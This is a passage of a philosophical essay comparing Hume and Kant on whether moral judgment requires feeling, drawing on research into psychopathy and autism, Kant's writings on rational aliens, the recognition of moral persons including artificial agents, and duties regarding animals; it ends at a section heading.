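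The visitor could do all of this, perhaps better than we can. If it told us that our charity was keeping people poor, we would have to listen. But on Hume's view it would only be describing consequences, and we would still need a sentiment to approve or condemn them, just as we needed one to condemn Nero's crime.

Hume also argues that reason can't move anyone to act. Learning that a medicine cures gout won't make me take it unless I care about having gout. If reason can't start an action, it can't stop one either, because only another impulse can oppose an impulse. Hume thinks that when I stay at home to work although I long to go out, I am held back by a calm passion, which I may mistake for reason. He adds that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false and can't contradict reason. Morality does move people, he says, so its rules can't be conclusions of reason.

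That last step assumes that a moral judgment always has some power to move the person who makes it. A nurse at the end of a double shift may know that she ought to check on one more patient and feel nothing about it. She still seems to have made the judgment. Hume can reply that she used to care and would care again after a night's sleep, which is probably true. But then his argument shows only that a moral judge must normally have feelings, and it is less clear why someone who had never had them couldn't know what the nurse knows.

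### A feeling that reason produces

Kant rejected moral feeling as the source of the moral law, but he didn't think human beings could do without it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he lists moral feeling, conscience, love of other people and self-respect as conditions for being open to the idea of duty at all. By moral feeling he means the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure simply from knowing that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. We can't have a duty to acquire this capacity, since we couldn't have any duties without it, but we do have a duty to cultivate it. Kant says that no human being is entirely without moral feeling, and that someone who was would be "morally dead".

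Hume could have agreed with that last sentence. But Kant still holds, as he did against the moral sense theory, that moral judgment comes first and the feeling follows from it.

Kant tries to explain in the *Critique of Practical Reason* how recognising a law could produce a feeling. We all have desires, and we tend to treat them as if they settled what ought to happen. Kant calls this self-conceit. The moral law strikes it down, and it hurts to have our desires and our good opinion of ourselves thwarted. So we can know, without observing anybody, that the law will cause some pain in any being that has desires. But the law comes from our own reason, and whatever removes an obstacle to reason also helps it. We therefore look up to the law that humbled us, and this feeling is respect. Kant says his own spirit bows, whether he wants it to or not, when he meets a humble, ordinary man who is more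 upright than he is.

In the *Groundwork* Kant calls respect a feeling "self-wrought" by a rational concept, unlike inclination and fear, which come from outside influences. But his argument in the *Critique* explains the pain of a thwarted desire better than it explains respect. A driver who gets a parking ticket feels that pain too, and he usually resents the warden. To explain respect, Kant needs us to see the moral law as our own rather than imposed on us, and his only support for this is the "fact of reason", our immediate consciousness of the law. Hume could accept everything Kant says about the upright man and call the feeling approval, mixed with some wounded pride.

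Kant holds that respect for the moral law is an effect on feeling, so a being must have sensibility, the capacity to be affected by feelings and desires, in order to have it. He therefore says in the second *Critique* that we can't ascribe respect for the law to a supreme being, or to any being free of sensibility. This seems at first to conflict with his remark that a man without moral feeling is morally dead, since the same would then be true of God.

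The answer must be that the morally dead man still has all his other feelings. He wants money, comfort and revenge, and has no moral feeling to restrain those desires. God has no such desires for respect to overcome. On Kant's view, a being needs moral feeling only if it has other feelings that could lead it astray. The visitor has none, so its lack of moral feeling doesn't make it morally dead. The clever agent who deceives people whenever it benefits from doing so is much closer to Kant's morally dead man, if it has desires and no respect to check them.

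Scholars disagree about what role Kant gives to respect for the moral law in human action. On one reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls intellectualist, reason moves the will directly and we feel respect as a result. On the affectivist reading, reason produces the feeling and the feeling moves the will. Kant's texts give good support to both. If the affectivists are right, Hume and Kant agree that human beings never act without feeling, but disagree about whether reason can create a feeling of its own. Even so, Kant can't hold that every rational will works this way, because he thinks God's does not.

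Kant also thought that we need ordinary feelings to apply the moral law well. Someone with no sense of other people's moods may not notice that his help is condescending, or that his friendly teasing has become mockery. Kant says that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion, partly because it gets us to do things that the thought of duty alone might not. A rational being without these feelings would have to learn all this by watching us. It would probably make some awkward mistakes, but it would still be a moral agent, just as tactless people are.

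Hume and Kant disagree sharply about someone who acts from duty alone. Kant thinks that a man who visits his sick brother only because he ought to has done something of special moral worth. Hume thinks that the man has a defect and may well reproach himself for not feeling more. A rational being without feelings could at best act as this man does, from duty alone. Kant could therefore admire its honesty without reservation, while Hume would still find something missing.

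### Do psychopathic offenders know right from wrong?

Neither philosopher believed that any human being entirely lacked moral feeling. Psychiatrists have since described people who seem to have almost none. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor self-control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In prisons and secure hospitals, assessors usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has twenty items worth up to two points each. The usual threshold for psychopathy is a score of 25 or 30.

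The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man. The patient could repeat the words and say that he understood, but had no way of realising that he didn't. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea of moral colour-blindness through two centuries of psychiatry. The comparison would have appealed to Hume, who had likened virtue and vice to colours. If it is accurate, people who lack the relevant feelings can talk about morality without making moral judgments.

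In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested this with a task researchers had designed for children. From about the age of three, children distinguish rules that depend on authority from rules that don't. They say it would be all right to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but wrong to hit someone even if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral. Blair suspected that children learn the difference because other people's distress upsets them. If so, psychopaths should not have learnt it.

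He read short stories about such acts to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in high-security hospitals in England. He expected the psychopaths to say that hitting would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Instead, they said that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, calls this overclassifying, because the psychopaths treated nearly every rule as independent of authority. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

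Blair took the result to show that these men couldn't tell the two kinds of rule apart. He suggested that they called everything wrong to show that they had reformed. But a man who knew the difference and wanted to be released might give the same answers. Twenty people is also a very small sample for a conclusion that, as Sackris shows, several well-known philosophers and psychologists later relied on.

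Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. They had 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The paper concludes that the evidence is not enough to infer that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

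This is a better test than Blair's, but a prisoner can pass it by remembering which acts other people find shocking, just as a colour-blind man can sort crayons correctly by reading their labels. So the result shows that these men know what the rest of us count as a moral wrong, but not whether they count it as one themselves. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study of American adults that tried to separate the two by asking some participants whether they found an action acceptable themselves, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ a little from others in both judgments.

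Larger samples also suggest a small difference. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies asked people whether they would kill one person to save several, and others asked which considerations matter most in a dilemma, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. None used Blair's task. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

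Another problem with the dilemmas is that Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to kill one person to save more as a sign of abnormal judgment, because most people are reluctant to do it. A utilitarian would say that the unusual answer is often the right one. The studies can therefore show that people with psychopathic traits answer somewhat differently, but not that their answers are worse.

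The same is true of a study that points the other way. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked offenders about accidents in which someone hurts another person through an innocent mistake. Psychopathic offenders judged these acts more permissible than other offenders did, probably because most of us feel for the victim and some of that feeling turns into blame, even when we know the agent meant no harm. So feeling does seem to shape our moral judgments. But Kant thought the worth of an action depends on the principle behind it and not on its results, so he might well have preferred the psychopaths' answer.

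These studies matter to the dispute only if psychopathic people lack feeling for others, and this too is now in doubt. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues, who collected 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with the Hare checklist. Of 1,672 results, 89 per cent showed no significant effect. The reviewers found little evidence that people with high scores have less empathy than people with lower scores.

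The studies with more statistical power had an even larger share of null results, so the count is unlikely to be hiding a real difference just because small studies often miss one. A better reason for doubt is what the studies measured. Many used questionnaires, on which a practised liar can describe himself as warm-hearted. Others asked people to name the emotion in a photograph of a face, which a torturer may do very well. For Hume, sympathy requires the belief that someone is afraid to turn into something like fear in oneself, and a person can recognise fear without this happening.

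Blair and colleagues came closer to testing this in 1997, in a study that Sackris describes. They showed psychopathic and other men pictures of crying faces, threats such as a snake or a shark, and ordinary objects such as books. They measured changes in skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. The psychopathic men responded less than the others to the crying faces, but just as much to the threats. If that is typical, psychopathic people respond less to other people's distress but still have plenty of feeling. They would then be a fair test of Hume's theory, though not a good model for a visitor who feels nothing.

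Sackris thinks the search for moral colour-blindness is mistaken. In his view, we have no separate faculty for moral judgment, only a general capacity to judge that we apply to moral and other questions, so no injury or disorder could disable moral judgment alone. This is a serious objection to Hutcheson, who believed in a distinct moral sense. It is a weaker objection to Hume, who explains moral approval through sympathy, the same process by which we catch a friend's good mood. Hume's account already implies that a person with weak sympathy should have trouble with much more than moral judgment.

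### Autism and moral agency

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that we should look at autistic people. At the time, many researchers held that they lacked empathy, much as psychopaths were supposed to. If lack of empathy explains why psychopaths behave badly, autistic people should behave badly too, but they are often conscientious, and some are unusually strict about fairness and honesty.

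Kennett drew on autistic people's own accounts of how they deal with others. Some said that they couldn't tell intuitively what another person felt or wanted, and had to work it out from rules and past experience. They made the effort because they thought other people's interests gave them a reason to. Kennett concluded that a moral agent must be able to be moved by the thought that something is a reason, and that this supports Kant against Hume. In her view, psychopaths lack a proper concern for reasons. They often ignore even their own long-term interests, which a cold but rational egoist would not do.

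Victoria McGeer replied in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008) that Kennett had overlooked feelings other than empathy. She agreed that autistic people can be full moral agents, but she thought many of them have another strong feeling, a desire for order. It may start as a way of coping with a confusing social world and can grow into a passion for rules that everyone keeps. McGeer suggested that human morality draws on several kinds of concern, including for other people's welfare, for one's place in a social group, and for some larger order or meaning. People may rely on these in different proportions, and she thought psychopaths were deficient in all of them. She therefore took autism to support a broader version of Hume's view rather than Kant's.

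A desire for order can't be the whole explanation. Someone who loves order may be content with a rule that left-handed people pay double, provided everyone applies it consistently. To object that the rule is unfair, he has to care about what it does to left-handed people, or see that being left-handed is no reason to charge them more. McGeer could call the first a feeling, and Kennett could call the second an exercise of reason.

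More fundamentally, both philosophers were arguing about a picture of autism that now looks wrong. "Empathy" can mean working out what someone thinks or feels, or it can mean being affected by it. In a small 2008 study, Isabel Dziobek and colleagues tested these separately in 17 adults diagnosed with Asperger syndrome, which clinicians now include under autism, and 18 other adults. The autistic group did worse at identifying what people in photographs were feeling, but reported being just as concerned for them. Later findings vary with the measure, and autistic people differ from one another. Some of the difficulty that researchers once attributed to autism may come from alexithymia, which is trouble identifying one's own emotions. Alexithymia is much more common among autistic people than in the general population, but many autistic people don't have it.

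The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the double empathy problem. Non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people, but few people conclude from this that non-autistic people lack empathy. On this view, an autistic woman who has to work out what her colleagues feel may be like an immigrant who didn't grow up with the local manners, and her colleagues would find her just as hard to read if they tried.

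Blair's own results fit this newer picture. In 1996 he gave autistic children the task he had used with psychopaths, and they distinguished moral from conventional rules, even the children who failed standard tests of understanding that another person can have a false belief. In a later study, autistic children responded physically to pictures of people in distress, although they had trouble working out what others were thinking.

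Autistic people don't give Kennett the example she needs. They show that someone can be thoroughly moral without an easy, intuitive grasp of other minds, but Hume has no reason to deny this. His sympathy begins with a belief about what another creature feels, and he doesn't require us to reach that belief quickly. A woman who takes an hour to realise that she has hurt her friend, and then feels terrible about it, has gone through every step he describes. Kennett may still be right that a thought about reasons can move us. But to show that it can do so without feeling, she would need people who have no concern for others, and most autistic people do care about others.

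### From human cases to other minds

Even perfect studies of human beings couldn't fully settle whether moral judgment needs human feeling. If psychologists established that every human being who lacks sympathy fails to understand morality, we would learn only how human beings come to understand it. Other kinds of beings might understand it without sympathy, just as a balloon can fly without the wings a bird needs. Kant could accept the finding without giving up anything important, since he already held that human beings need moral feeling and that God doesn't.

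We would learn more from the opposite finding, a human being who had no feelings for others and still made real moral judgments. One such person would show that moral judgment doesn't require those feelings, in humans or in anyone else. Some of the prisoners in the 2012 study may be such people. To find out, we would have to know that they lacked the feelings, which the 2025 review makes doubtful, and that they weren't just repeating what they had heard. They grew up among people who winced at cruelty and scolded them for it, so a prisoner who says that hitting is wrong may have learned to say so from people who do have those feelings.

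We could test whether someone has only memorised our moral verdicts by asking him about a practice that nobody has yet praised or condemned. A colour-blind man knows that ripe tomatoes are red because people have told him so, but he may not be able to tell the colour of an unfamiliar fruit. Someone who had only memorised our verdicts should have the same trouble with such a practice. If he could see for himself that it was unfair, and explain why in a way that changed our minds, it would be hard to say that he had only learnt the words.

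Hume would then ask what led him to call the practice *unfair* rather than just notice that some people did badly out of it. Kant would answer that he saw that those people could never have agreed to it. The visitor could give the same reason. But Hume and Kant disagreed about whether anyone could treat it as a reason without caring about something, and no experiment can settle that if all its subjects care about something.

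## How a moral being unlike us could be recognised

So far we have supposed that the visitor from another planet reasons and has no feelings. If it landed, we would have to find out whether this was true from its words and movements alone. Hume saw no way to ascribe our sentiments to superior beings, because we have no experience of such beings. Kant thinks the moral law binds anything that has reason and a will, so he needs some way of telling whether the visitor has both, but he doesn't need to know what it feels.

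### Whether Kant has Hume's problem

Some of what Kant calls reason is easy to observe. If the visitor repairs its ship and beats us at chess, it can plan. But Kant thinks a being could plan perfectly without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. To recognise the visitor as a moral being, we need to know whether it can do something because it ought to, whatever else it wants, and in Kant's view this requires freedom.

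Experience can't reveal freedom of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant held that every event we experience has a cause, and that freedom can belong only to things as they are apart from our experience, which we can think about but can't know. If the visitor returns a purse it has found, someone who knew enough could trace the movement to earlier events in its body, just as they could if a human being returned it.

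We don't observe freedom, even in ourselves. Kant says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that we know our own freedom "only through the moral imperative". I can know only my own freedom this way, because I am not aware of anyone else's duty as I am of my own.

So Kant has difficulty recognising a moral being even when it is another human. Hume can infer what a dog feels, and he has difficulty only with beings whose bodies and behaviour are nothing like ours.

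*Humanity as an Ideal and as an End in Itself* raises a related puzzle. Kant wants the supreme principle of morality to rest on reason alone, yet one version of it is about how to treat humanity, and we seem to learn about human beings from experience. Kant could answer that we know through reason what humanity is and learn from experience which beings have it, just as we know from geometry what a circle is but have to look at a plate to see whether it is round. However, we can measure a plate, and Kant thinks no measurement could show whether a being is free.

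### Duties only to persons we have met

Elsewhere in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, in a passage that *Kant's Treatment of Animals* quotes, Kant makes experience a condition of owing anyone a duty. In outline, he argues:

1. To have a duty to someone is to be bound by that being's will.
2. So the being must be a person.
3. The person must also be "given as an object of experience".
4. Human beings are the only beings we know from experience that can bind others or be bound.
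5. So human beings have duties only to human beings.

Kant's reason for the third step is that a duty to someone requires us to further what that person wills, and we can do this only for a being that exists, not for one we have merely thought of. I can ask a sick neighbour what she needs and bring it to her. If I owe her money, she can demand it or let me off. No angel has ever told us what it needs, and we have no way to provide it, so on Kant's account we have no duties to angels.

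Kant therefore holds that we owe no duties to God or angels, although the moral law extends to them. He thinks we do have duties *regarding* God, such as the duty to think of all our duties as divine commands, but that we owe these to ourselves.

This is very close to Hume's letter. Both men point out that we have no experience of beings above us. Hume concludes that only human beings share our moral judgments, which still allows us to protect dogs. Kant concludes that we owe duties only to human beings, but he can still hold that the moral law binds angels, if there are any. He can say that angels ought never to deceive us, or at least that they never would if their wills are holy, while denying that we owe them the same honesty.

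If a rational being from another planet landed here, Kant's moral law would apply to it unchanged, and we would immediately have duties to it. On Hume's account, its arrival would only let us start finding out whether it had sentiments like ours.

Kant is less clear about whether we have duties to rational beings we haven't met. In the introduction to the same book, he says that philosophy has no place for duties of right to God, because God isn't an object of *possible* experience. Being an object of possible experience is a weaker condition than the one in the later passage, and the inhabitants of another planet would satisfy it, because we could meet them. So we may already have duties to them if Kant means that we have duties to any person we could meet, but not if he means only persons of a kind we have met.

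The weaker condition seems better. Suppose we are about to crash a spacecraft full of poisonous waste into a planet, and we have good evidence that rational beings live there. We don't know much about what they want, but we can guess that they don't want to be poisoned. It would be odd to say that we owe them nothing until somebody has met one of them, since we seem to owe something to the people who will be born two hundred years from now, and nobody has met them either.

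Whichever condition Kant means, his fourth step has a further problem. He says that experience acquaints us with no other being capable of obligation, which seems to assume that experience has shown us that *human beings* are capable of it. By his own account, experience can show us their bodies and behaviour but not their freedom.

### Minds graded by distance from the sun

Kant was interested in rational beings on other planets throughout his life. His *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), published when he was thirty, ends by trying to compare them. He thought most planets had inhabitants or would have them one day, but he allowed that some might be empty. In a passage reprinted in Freunde Kants' *Kant Zitate* (2024), he says that someone who thought God's wisdom ruled out empty planets might as well deny that the Earth has deserts and uninhabited islands.

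Kant supposed that living bodies consist of coarser matter near the sun and finer matter farther away, and that a mind can think only as well as its body lets it. The inhabitants of Mercury and Venus would therefore be duller than we are, and those of Jupiter and Saturn much quicker. He borrowed a joke from the poet Alexander Pope to say that the cleverest of them would look at Isaac Newton as we look at an ape.

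He also wondered which of these beings could sin. Those nearest the sun might be too controlled by their bodies to be responsible for what they did, and those farthest from it might be too wise to do wrong. Those on Earth, and perhaps Mars, might be dangerously in between, able to sin and responsible for it.

The physics was guesswork, and Kant's mature moral philosophy doesn't use it. In 1755 he suggested that a being's responsibility depends on what its body is made of, but in 1785 he held that the same moral law binds every rational being. He still placed human beings in the middle, now between animals and a holy will, and any other creature with both reason and desires would belong there too.

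In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant says we can test how firmly someone believes something by asking what they would bet on it. Kant himself would bet everything he had that at least one of the planets we can see is inhabited, if experience could settle the matter. Herrero Olivera (2021), in *Kant y los otros seres racionales*, distinguishes Kant's interest in whether such beings exist from his interest in what they would be like. She thinks the second is more important, because imagining another form of reason lets us look at our own from outside.

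### One species with nothing to compare it to

Kant returned to the subject in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798). He says that to describe the character of a species, we must compare it with others of the same general kind. To describe ours, we would need another rational species from somewhere else. Since we have never met one, he concludes that the problem of describing our own character is "quite insoluble".

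Someone who had only ever heard English could describe it in great detail, but couldn't tell which of its features belong to every language and which are peculiar to English. Likewise, we know that human beings reason, quarrel, tell jokes and fall in love, but we can't learn by observing them which of these things every rational being would do.

*Kant's Aliens* (Clark, 2001) discusses a passage that Kant cut from his draft of the book. In it, Kant says that human beings can't learn from experience what they ought to be. Pure reason, he says, gives us an ideal of humanity, and we see our frailties when we compare ourselves with it. Clark thinks rational beings from elsewhere replaced this ideal in the published version.

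Comparing ourselves with the ideal shows us that we break promises, but we would have to compare ourselves with the visitor's species to find out whether this is a human failing or one that most rational beings share.

The remark in the *Anthropology* is awkward for Kant's moral philosophy. If knowing one rational species isn't enough to tell us what is peculiar to human beings, it is unclear how Kant can be sure that the moral law isn't peculiar to them. Schopenhauer made a similar complaint, and a Kantian can again reply that we don't discover the law by observing our species. But a quirk in how human beings think can make an argument seem compelling to all of us, and we would have trouble noticing it.

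A second rational species would provide a useful check. If it had worked out the same moral law without our help, even a follower of Hume might be impressed. If it had worked out a different one, a Kantian would be tempted to say that its members weren't fully rational. He might be right, but he would have to show where they had gone wrong. Otherwise he would be using agreement with us as his test of reason, and finding that all rational beings agree with us would be worthless.

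We might also fail to notice a rational being. If it looked like a puddle, for example, we might never think of asking it anything. Clark quotes Kant's remark, earlier in the *Anthropology*, that we can't think of any suitable form for a rational being except the human one. Kant is describing a limit of our imagination, so his remark doesn't rule out rational beings with other forms.

### Beings who can only think aloud

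On the last pages of the *Anthropology*, Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can't have a thought without saying it aloud, whether they are alone or in company, awake or asleep. Cohen (2008) calls them "sincere aliens" in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*.

Kant doubts that beings who could not hide their thoughts could live in peace unless they were "as pure as angels", since they would hear every unkind thought they had about each other. Cohen argues that Kant regards our ability to hide our thoughts both as a sign of something bad in us and as part of the remedy, because many of the thoughts we hide are unkind and hiding them lets us live together. Kant doesn't count ordinary politeness as lying, since everyone knows it isn't meant literally.

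Concealment is therefore a human trait, or at least not one that reason requires. The sincere aliens would reason but, like mind readers, would have no use for a rule against lying. Kant uses this imaginary species to make a comparison that he says we can't make by observation. The example shows that a rational being need not be able to keep a secret, but it doesn't show whether most can.

Human beings are hard to read. Kant notes that when a man blushes at an accusation, we can't tell whether he is guilty, has a delicate sense of honour, or is just ashamed that anyone would think such a thing of him. Cohen points out that someone studying the sincere aliens would not have this trouble, because they couldn't help telling him what they were thinking.

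Suppose we overhear one of the sincere aliens finding a purse. It says that it would love to keep the money but must give it back because it belongs to somebody else. Then it does so. This is better evidence of a moral motive than any human can offer us, since the alien can't be pretending. Kant thinks that humans never fully know their own motives, but Cohen takes the sincere aliens to be open to themselves as well as to others.

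Even so, we wouldn't have observed the alien's freedom. A thought spoken aloud is still an event with a cause, so Kant's difficulty about recognising moral beings would remain even if nobody could hide their thoughts.

### Judging others by analogy

Kant never explained in detail how we recognise that someone is a moral person. Thorpe, in *Kant, Guyer, and Tomasello on the Capacity to Recognize the Humanity of Others*, discusses a solution the philosopher Paul Guyer offers on Kant's behalf. On Guyer's account, I know how my own thoughts and feelings relate to my outward behaviour. Other people look and behave much as I do, so I infer that they have an inner life like mine and are probably free and rational too.

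Hume used the same method, analogy, to infer what dogs feel. Guyer admits that analogy can never give us certainty, but thinks we should treat others as persons anyway, because abusing a person would be much worse than respecting something that isn't one. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if we can't prove that he exists. Guyer adds that our uncertainty about other people's freedom should make us more merciful when we judge them.

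Thorpe thinks this gets both our experience and our morality wrong. We hear a baby's scream as a cry for help, without first noticing that the baby resembles us and inferring that it wants help. And when we doubt that a wrongdoer is a person, we are less likely to show him mercy than to regard him as we would a rabid dog, which we neither punish nor forgive.

Some of Thorpe's evidence comes from the Holocaust. Members of the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi killing squads, shot thousands of Jews at close range. According to John Doris, whom Thorpe quotes, their commanders apparently expected them to work for only an hour at a time and gave them plenty of alcohol, although the task wasn't physically demanding. Thorpe argues that these men had to work hard to ignore their victims' humanity, and that this would have been much easier if they had recognised it only by analogy.

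This is good evidence that we don't usually *reach* our belief in other people's humanity by inference, but we may still need an inference to *justify* the belief when someone asks us to. I recognise my sister's voice on the telephone immediately, but if I had reason to suspect an impostor, I would compare what she said with what I know about her. With the visitor, we would have reason for doubt from the beginning.

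### Finding out by working together

Thorpe thinks there is no theoretical test for moral persons, and that recognising them is a practical skill, like knowing how to dance. On this account, the beings who deserve respect are those who can treat others as ends and join us in an ethical community. Thorpe suggests understanding this ability as the capacity for shared cooperative activity, in which each partner responds to the other and both want to achieve the goal *together*.

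This idea comes from work in developmental psychology. Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello describe experiments in which an adult stopped in the middle of a joint activity. Every young child tried at least once to bring the adult back, but no chimpanzee did. Moll and Tomasello concluded that the children, unlike the chimpanzees, had committed themselves to a shared goal. Thorpe notes that many primatologists disagree with them about apes.

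If Thorpe is right, the only way to find out whether we can cooperate with a being is to try. Suppose a tree has fallen across the road, and the visitor picks up one end when we pick up the other. We stop halfway to see what it will do, and it beckons us back. This suggests that it can cooperate with us, although it hasn't said a word. Thorpe's account doesn't require language, so it could include babies and perhaps some animals. It also allows for degrees, because some beings can take part in simple joint activities but not complicated ones. Thorpe says Kant might not have accepted either result.

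We have no proof that we can reliably recognise persons. Thorpe thinks we must assume that we can, because morality would be an empty fantasy if we couldn't tell whom to respect. Kant calls this kind of assumption a *postulate of practical reason*, something we can't know but have to assume in order to act as we should.

The assumption is reasonable for human beings, but it helps us much less with the visitor. Thorpe cites research showing that babies can tell their mother's face from a stranger's within days of birth, and that they respond differently to human voices than to other sounds. A skill that starts from faces and voices may not work at all on a being that has neither, even if we badly need to be right about that being.

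Cooperation is also weaker evidence than it seems, since burglars can cooperate too. The clever agent would beckon us back to the tree if it wanted the road clear and couldn't lift the tree alone. Thorpe requires cooperation based on mutual respect, which would exclude the clever agent. But lifting a tree together doesn't show whether the visitor respects us or only needs our help.

### Would an alien die for a principle?

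Hamblin-Yule (2023), in *The Gallows Alien*, proposes the kind of test that Thorpe thinks we can't have. On this view, a moral person is a being that can act from duty even against all its desires. I find this capacity in myself as something that belongs to human beings in general, so I can credit other human beings with it. I can't credit an alien with it on the same basis, however dutiful it seems, because I don't know that its outward behaviour has the same inner causes as mine.

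Hamblin-Yule first sets aside ordinary sacrifices, in which a stronger desire outweighs a weaker one. A shopkeeper gives up an easy profit to keep a customer, her dog stops barking at the mailman to earn a treat, and a mouse that loves cheese leaves it alone if a cat is sitting next to it.

A *moral sacrifice* is different because someone makes it only because she believes she ought to. In Kant's example, a man must decide whether to make such a sacrifice when his ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence. Hamblin-Yule concludes that we may count an alien species as persons if we see at least one member give up its life for what it takes to be its duty. We may then extend the judgment to the rest of the species, as we do with human beings.

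The main difficulty is knowing *why* the alien died. A honeybee dies when it stings an intruder, and nobody thinks it does so from duty. Hamblin-Yule acknowledges that motives are often hard to tell apart. A human martyr may be hoping for heaven, and a soldier may die because he can't bear to let his friends down. To rule out such explanations for an alien, we would have to know what it loved, what it hoped for and what it thought it was doing. If we knew all that, we would already have most of the evidence we needed, and its death would add little.

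The test also requires more than Kant does. As Hamblin-Yule says, it doesn't matter to Kant whether the man threatened with the gallows actually refuses to lie, as long as he knows that he *could*. So an alien might be a moral person even if neither it nor any of its relatives had ever died for a principle, perhaps because they had decent rulers who never forced that choice on them.

Our visitor could never pass the test. It has no love of life to overcome, so even if it died to keep a promise, it would give up nothing it cared about. A holy will would fail for a similar reason. The test can therefore identify only moral persons who have desires, and a being that fails it may still be a moral person.

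In practice, it would be wrong to wait for a death before showing the visitor any respect. Guyer's wager seems right. If there is a fair chance that the visitor is a person, we shouldn't lock it up or take its ship, and we lose little by leaving it alone. But the wager doesn't justify trusting it. If we lend our savings to the clever agent because it might be a moral person, we will probably lose them. So we can begin with restraint, and rely on the visitor's word only when it has given us reason to.

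### Artificial agents

Philosophers influenced by Kant now discuss artificial agents alongside God, angels and aliens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kant's moral philosophy, an artificial agent would be a competent moral person only if it necessarily regarded itself as free. It would have to see itself as able to go beyond its instructions and models, and as bound by universal standards that it imposed on itself. Working out the best means to an end wouldn't be enough.

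According to the article, Kant says much less about why we should regard *others* as moral persons than about why we must regard ourselves as such. His arguments about others often rely on analogies between how we must see ourselves and how they seem to see themselves. To apply these arguments to an artificial agent, we would have to start with its conception of itself, if it had one. It might see itself quite differently from how we see ourselves, or it might merely imitate the behaviour we associate with moral persons.

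The article says that we seem to be far from developing agents that conceive of themselves as self-legislating, and farther still from developing ones that could convince us that they do. On this view, a machine that could prove any theorem would still not be a moral person unless it held itself to a law of its own. Better performance alone therefore wouldn't prove this judgment wrong. It is hard to say what would, since a machine that did hold itself to a law might look just like one that imitated this perfectly.

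The philosopher John Danaher defends an opposing view in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). He argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that has moral standing, we should accept that it has moral standing too, because behaviour is also our best evidence about one another. Danaher asks whether we can wrong a robot, while the encyclopedia's discussion is mainly about whether a robot could be a moral agent. On his view, a robot that behaved like a dog might have standing without being able to make a promise. But if behaviour is good enough evidence of standing, one could ask why it isn't also good enough evidence of agency.

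A Kantian can reply that the same behaviour may be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. When a woman says she ought to return a purse, we have no reason to think she is built differently from us. If engineers designed a machine to talk as people do, we can explain why it says the same thing without supposing that it recognises any duty. Danaher could answer that we can also explain the woman's words by her upbringing, and we don't conclude that she doesn't mean them.

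## What is owed to animals

A dog is clearly not a moral agent. It can't make a promise or hold us to one, and nobody supposes that it acts out of duty. But it feels pain and fear, and it grows fond of people. Hume and Kant agree on this. Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, notes that Kant, unlike followers of the French philosopher René Descartes, didn't think animals were machines, and that he described them as having sensation and choice.

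Hume and Kant disagree about whether we can wrong a being that feels but can't grasp a moral law. If a man kicks his dog for fun, under Hume's theory we can blame him for what he does to the dog. Kant blames him too, but denies that he wrongs the dog.

### Duties about animals and duties to them

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says we can have a duty only to a being that we have met in experience and that has a will that can bind us. God and angels fail the first condition. Animals meet it but fail the second.

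A neighbour I owe money to can change what I ought to do by forgiving the debt. My dog can bark for its dinner, but on Kant's view it can't place me under an obligation, because it has no idea of a law that holds for both of us. So I have duties *regarding* the dog but none *to* it. Kant thinks we easily confuse the two, and that we make the same mistake about plants and other beautiful things in nature. We don't owe it to these things not to destroy them wantonly, but we still shouldn't, because learning to love something we have no use for is good preparation for morality.

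Kant argues that animals can't place us under obligations, and concludes from this that they are not ends in themselves. As Korsgaard (2004) points out in *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture on Kant and animals, this argument doesn't depend on animals being less precious than human beings.

Kant is blunter in the *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive in his students' notes, where he says that animals are not self-conscious and exist only as means to an end, which is man. In an essay of 1786, he imagines the moment when a man first told a sheep that nature had given it its skin for his use, not its own. From then on, Kant says, the man no longer saw animals as fellow creatures. Korsgaard finds it haunting that the man still speaks to the sheep as he stops seeing it as a fellow creature.

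The claim that animals lack self-consciousness now looks doubtful. Sebo's *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals* (2005) cites research in which chimpanzees and bonobos represented themselves and others, communicated with symbols and solved simple logical problems. Korsgaard adds that an animal that answers to its name, or knows its place in a group, seems to have some sense of itself. But this evidence does not necessarily refute Kant's argument about wills. A puppy that has met a porcupine learns to avoid porcupines, which shows intelligence. To be rational in Kant's sense, it would also have to notice that it was inclined to run away and ask whether it should.

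### The old dog

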